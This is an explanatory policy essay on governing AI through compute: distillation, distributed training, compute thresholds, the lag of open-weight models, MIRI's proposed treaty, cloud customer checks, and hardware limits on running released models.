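A developer who distils a model collects answers from a stronger "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token then writes a billion tokens of answers, which takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the student on those answers takes another 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Together these steps add about 0.03% to the student's total. The total doesn't include the teacher's own training, which might have taken 10^26 FLOP.

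A law could also count the compute used to train the teacher model, but then almost any small model that had learned from a popular chatbot would exceed the threshold. Developers often don't know how much of the text they collect from the internet came from other models.

Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, since somebody has to train the teacher first. The developer of a closed teacher can close the accounts of customers who request suspiciously many answers. This may have had some effect, since American defences reportedly helped delay GLM-5.5. A customer who spreads the requests over many accounts is harder to notice, and a billion tokens would cost only $10,000 at $10 per million. If the teacher has open weights, the student's developer can run it privately, and nobody can cut off access.

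### Compute spent after pre-training

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 13 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, though its recorded training compute is only about a quarter greater. Much of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Such reasoning models have sped up progress. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that the leading models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

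Compute used for reinforcement learning can count toward a threshold if the law includes later training, as California's does. Hooker noted that extra compute used when a model answers can improve its answers, but a threshold can't include this compute because nobody knows at the time of training how long users will let the model run.

The extra compute costs money each time someone uses the model this way, so it limits a company with millions of customers more than an attacker with one difficult question. Aguirre's proposed cap would count this compute, but somebody would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them.

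### Training at many sites

A developer could also use the same total compute but spread the chips across several sites. Chips in a data centre normally exchange results after every training step, over connections of 400 gigabits a second or more. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result.

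*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a developer links several clusters. In decentralised training, a community of volunteers contributes the computing power, so there is no single operator to order to stop. A company that links several huge data centres because no single site can get enough electricity is not hiding anything, and inspectors could visit each one.

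The largest published training run with DiLoCo methods produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing rather than waiting for data, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in one data centre. The main loss of efficiency comes from copies of the model diverging between exchanges, so that combining them wastes some of what each has learned.

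Rahman concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed the existing thresholds at sites too small for regulators to notice from their power use. His model relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and he considers its figures above 10^26 FLOP substantially uncertain. He thinks the best defences would include a register of chips, rewards for informers and ordinary intelligence work. A register would help because training across small sites is less efficient and so needs more chips. Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help much. In its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international agreements, MIRI also expects distributed training and better algorithms to weaken indirect monitoring, and it recommends research on secure chips.

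A training run of 10^26 FLOP is above California's threshold even if the chips are spread across a hundred buildings, so a developer who concealed it would be breaking the law. But if more efficient training produces an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP, the run is below the threshold and the developer is complying with the law.

### How long others have to prepare

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training undermines control through computing power less than it first appears to. Cheaper training has an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from the same budget. Better algorithms help both a company that spends $1 million and one that spends $1 billion, so the bigger spender stays ahead and will usually be the first to reach a new ability, including a dangerous one.

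On this view, a government that watches only the largest developers will see the most serious dangers first, "at least for a time". It can then share warnings and develop defences before others catch up. A leading company might use its best model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Gundlach and colleagues' findings support this argument, because algorithms that work best at large scale help the leaders more.

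The argument has exceptions, most of which Pilz and colleagues discuss. The leaders lose their advantage if further gains in performance stop being useful. Some dangerous abilities may appear first in specialised models that need little compute, such as tools for biology. In some fields, an attacker with a weaker model may still beat a defender with a stronger one. Developers can also end the interval immediately by publishing their models' weights.

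That last exception is now the most important in practice. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and measured the time since the last date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

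Four months is shorter than every period in the above table of falling compute, so someone who wants to use a new ability will usually get it sooner by waiting for a company to publish a similar model than by waiting until they can afford to train one themselves.

The true lag between closed and open-weight models is probably longer than measured. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the gap on Epoch AI's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, but notes that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups instead of the software that companies train their models to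 work with. A government that learned of a danger on the day a closed model came out might therefore have roughly half a year to respond before open-weight models caught up.

### Lower thresholds, capability triggers and rules on developers

To keep covering the same abilities, California would have to divide its threshold by g every year. After three years, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if g is 3, which about 1,100 H100s could perform in 100 days. If g is 6, it would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which 135 H100s could perform in the same time, and many universities and start-ups could obtain that many. If g is 16, it would be 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and seven H100s would be enough.

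A lower threshold would also cover models that aren't a concern. Llama 2 70B took 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, well below the original GPT-4. Lawmakers could exempt old models, but a new model trained just as inefficiently would still be covered. Hooker's moving threshold would instead rise as the leading models grow. Lawmakers have to choose between raising the threshold to track the leading models and lowering it to track a fixed level of danger.

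A capability trigger avoids that choice because duties apply once a model can do a specified thing, however much compute its training used. Some companies already have such triggers in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their triggers for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the pace, or two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. The paper proposes a common trigger of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months, measured mainly by Epoch AI's index.

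An AI that speeds up research could make compute thresholds obsolete very quickly, because it would raise g. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that hardware no longer limits their progress. Nobody knows whether this can happen, though evidence that the best algorithms need large scale makes it somewhat less likely.

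The proposed trigger would respond late, since it requires three months of rapid progress, and officials would have to show that a particular model had caused that progress. Changes in the pace of progress are also hard to measure reliably. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but in simulations where the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A fivefold jump should be easier to tell from noise.

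Regulators can base triggers for other dangers, such as hacking, on direct tests of the model. Compute would still be useful as the first filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Regulators could also include models that score well on public tests or attract many users.

Governments could also regulate developers rather than individual models, which fits Pilz and colleagues' argument for overseeing large investors in compute. A company whose total spending exceeded some level would have to assess all its models, including small distilled ones and those it uses only internally. Developers would find it harder to escape this rule by training more efficiently. DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, which would count toward total spending. The rule would not cover a small company that distilled a dangerous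 ability from someone else's model, and enforcing it against developers abroad would require help from foreign governments.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

MIRI's researchers think none of this is enough, because they expect superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. Their proposed treaty, as Rahman describes it, would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal but be monitored. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that a coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

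The limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, is a hundredth of California's threshold, and exceeding it would be illegal rather than a reason to file a report. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times that much compute. The limit on clusters, 16 H100s, is stricter still. That many chips cost about $400,000, so a modest university laboratory could own more. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Rahman would tighten the rule further by also counting a cluster's memory, to make it harder to divide a large run among small sites.

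Better algorithms would weaken even these limits. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that capabilities would keep improving at a little over half their recent pace if training compute stopped growing. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, with the aim of stopping algorithmic progress completely. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic and assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in 5.7 years instead of 2.1. This would give the signatories several more years before they had to lower the limit again.

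Restricting research is probably the treaty's greatest drawback. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method is harder to detect because it may begin as a few lines of mathematics. Much of the same research also improves medical software or reduces electricity use. Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledges in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. The penalties he considers for violators include sanctions and destroying their infrastructure, which could start a war if the evidence was wrong.

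People who share MIRI's view of superintelligence may find those burdens acceptable, but they are far out of proportion to the risk for people who mainly fear fraud or hacking. Reporting duties with regular tests would be a better tradeoff for that second group.

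## Controlling released models through the hardware that runs them

Limits on training come too late for a model whose weights are already published. But people still need chips to run the model, so a government that controlled those chips could try to decide who used it and how much. Whether this would work depends on how much hardware the model needs and how long an attacker would need to run it.

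### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a user loads all its weights into the memory of one or more chips. The weights take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 500 GB (10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 bytes). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone, or 600 GB in this case. That just fits on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB (80 GB per H100). A model with 30 billion parameters has only 15 GB of weights at 4 bits, so it fits on one gaming card with 32 GB, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090.

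The prices below cover the chips but not the rest of the server. They assume $25,000 for an H100, Solaiman and colleagues' approximate figure for early 2025. The AI Bench, a website for people who run models at home, put a new RTX 5090 at $3,800 or more in mid-2026. The size of GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence, comes from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits, plus 20% | Chips needed | Price |
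|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 30 billion | 18 GB | One RTX 5090 | $3,800 or more |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 192 GB | 3 H100s | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 600 GB | 8 H100s | $200,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Over 1,200 GB | At least 16 H100s | At least $400,000 |

Using only some of a model's parameters for each token reduces computation but not memory. DeepSeek V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog about open-weight models. The chips still have to hold all 284 billion, which take up 142 GB at 4 bits each, far more than a gaming card has.

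Few people would buy a $200,000 server to ask a model some questions, but servers can also be rented. At the $1.80 an hour for each H100 that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a server with eight would cost about $346 a day. Rental prices have since changed, but even at triple that rate, it would cost a little over $1,000 a day.

Someone in no hurry can also keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and much slower. At one token a second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes almost three hours. That would be too slow for a company serving customers, but a person who wants an answer to one dangerous question could wait.

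### Models on a single gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match the performance of the world's best models. It estimated that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 GB for the cache that holds the conversation so far, and 2 GB for other software. It then compared the best open-weight models that would fit on such a card with the best models of any size.

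The small models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, 7.3 months on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

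These figures probably make home computers look more capable than they are. Epoch AI points out that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The calculation also assumes a conversation of 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models can average 20,000 for a single answer. A cache for that many tokens could take 16 GB, which would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although programmers have ways to shrink the cache. Answering exam questions is also much easier than working for hours on a task such as breaking into a company's network.

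Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models showed no newer measurement for gaming cards in late November 2026. The lag may be longer for harder tasks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who works on local AI, expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well in hacking tests as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If Osman is right, a gaming card will be about two years behind the best closed models at hacking.

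Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new ability of the leading models will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That seems right for anyone who can rent a server, since the best open-weight models of any size are only months behind, but it is less certain for people who have only a gaming computer.

### What cloud companies can check

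Most people who want to run a very large model will have to rent the chips, which gives cloud companies some control over these users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States require these companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold.

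In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues develop the proposal that cloud companies should protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, check that customers obey the rules, and cut off those who don't. They base this partly on airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. They consider cloud checks more precise than export controls because an exporter loses control of a chip on delivery, whereas a cloud company can cut off one customer at any time without affecting the others.

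Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use. Heim and colleagues think billing and basic technical data are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code or data. These records can't show what data a customer trained a model on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

The same limit would make it hard to enforce a ban on one open-weight model. A cloud company could see that a customer was running inference on eight chips, but not whether the model was banned or what the customer was asking it. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. Customers running a banned model wouldn't volunteer the proof, so the law would have to demand it from everyone. A business that runs the model itself and sells the answers, however, knows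 which model it is offering and can screen the requests.

American law doesn't yet require most of this. The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models, but the department doesn't appear to have adopted it. Heim and colleagues also wanted checks on American customers who used enough computing power to train a leading model, since a dangerous project could just as easily be in the United States. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access requires some customer checks, but only for data centres abroad.

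Even the full scheme would miss small jobs, because Heim and colleagues deliberately limit it to customers who could develop or run leading models on a large scale. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations each, so producing a million tokens takes

2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP.

That much computation is enough for a hundred long answers and is less than a billionth of California's threshold for training. A rule that applied to customers this small would cover nearly everybody who rents a chip, including students and tiny companies. A criminal could also use a stolen account whose real owner had passed the identity check.

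Stricter checks could also drive people away from the companies that keep records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, without a cloud company. It also cites a count of 30 countries with public cloud centres that offer GPUs. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, because AI companies could otherwise move. Someone who needs eight chips has to find only one foreign company that does not check its customers. There are far fewer places to get 10,000 chips, and a move of that size would be much harder to hide.

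The records would still be useful after an attack. If investigators traced the attack to a rented server, they could ask the cloud company who had paid for the server.

### One use and use at scale

Some harms need only one copy of a model and a few answers. A person who wants help making a poison, for example, might get everything the model can offer in an evening. Other harms need the model to keep running for as long as the attack lasts. Examples include a fraud that holds a separate conversation with each of a million victims, and a large fleet of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breaking into thousands of networks at once.

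Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server with eight H100s produces 5,000 tokens a second and each agent needs 50, so one server can run 100 agents. A fleet of 10,000 agents would need 100 servers, or 800 H100s, which would cost $20 million to buy or about $35,000 a day to rent at the 2024 price. A cloud company would notice a customer renting that many, and 800 H100s are just over the limit in BIS's remote-access rule.

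At the same speed, one 10,000-token answer takes 200 seconds on a hundredth of one server. If a government cut the attackers' supply of chips by 90%, the fleet would shrink to 1,000 agents, but the person with one question would still get an answer. Controlling hardware is therefore much better at limiting large-scale use than at preventing a single use. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses with major risks probably need other measures. For example, governments can restrict the sale of the chemicals that the would-be poisoner still has to obtain.

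Existing rules leave room for a good deal of harm. A thousand AI agents would need only 80 chips, about a tenth of BIS's limit, and could do serious damage if they were competent.

A fixed limit on computing power will also allow more agent work each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work (4.6 ÷ 2.6). If that continued for three years, the same limit would allow a fleet of agents almost six times as large.

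Prices are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, work that costs $35,000 a day now would cost $3,500 to $7,000 a day in a year. The paper also warns that much recent progress has depended on models that cost more to run, so costs won't fall as much for an attacker who needs the newest abilities.

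A shortage of chips would help the government. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Attackers who need hundreds of chips have to compete with businesses for them, and a rule that removed some of the supply would raise their costs further, though it would barely affect someone who rents one server for a day.

### When one exploit is enough

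An attack on many people may require very little use of AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the source code but not yet sent to users. An attacker can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and users remain vulnerable until they receive the update. To be attacked, a victim only had to open a link.

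The best counter-example to the claim that controlling hardware limits harm at scale is an attack that uses AI only to write a malicious program. An attacker could spend $1,000 on computing without attracting attention, then use the finished program against millions of people from an ordinary web server. The attacker no longer needs the AI by the time the first victim clicks, because the rest of the attack relies on copying a small file. The Conficker worm spread around the world in the same way, without any AI.

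The cost was low even with earlier models. In early 2026 Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to make its closed model Opus 4.6 attack a browser. Two attempts succeeded, but only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences. The two experiments were too different to show a trend in cost, but many criminals could afford either.

Limiting hardware limits attacks that need new AI work for each victim, but does little against attacks that reuse the same AI work on every victim. Many damaging intrusions need some new work for each victim, because after breaking in, an attacker has to find out how the network is arranged and which machines are worth reaching. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security executive says that GLM-5.2 can help attackers adapt to each system at this stage. A shortage of chips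 would limit how many companies attackers could target this thoroughly at once, but not how many people they could send the same malicious link.

Evidence from real attacks is still scarce. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Whether a limit on chips would have hindered them depends on how many agents they ran, since a few dozen could have shared one server. Polls that Epoch AI conducted with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That suggests cheap exploits hadn't yet caused widespread harm, but a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and the polls were only three months apart.

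Firefox's developers could do more about this particular danger than any chip regulator, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Chips that run only approved models

To stop someone from running a released model even once, a government would have to control home computers. Manufacturers already know how to build restricted machines. Games consoles, for example, run only programs the maker has approved. A law could similarly require graphics cards to block unapproved models.

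Altered copies would get past a list of banned models, so the card would need a list of permitted ones. A student who had fine-tuned a harmless model would then need permission to run it. The card would also have to distinguish AI models from games and scientific software, which do similar arithmetic. Hobbyists have defeated the restrictions on many consoles, and if one of them defeated the card's restrictions and published the method, others could use it.

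*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a milder limit on how much computing a chip will do for software whose identity hasn't been verified. The paper offers this as a defence against large-scale misuse. The limit would do little to stop someone who wanted only a few answers, and it wouldn't affect an RTX 5090 bought in 2025, which will run a 30-billion-parameter model for as long as the card works.
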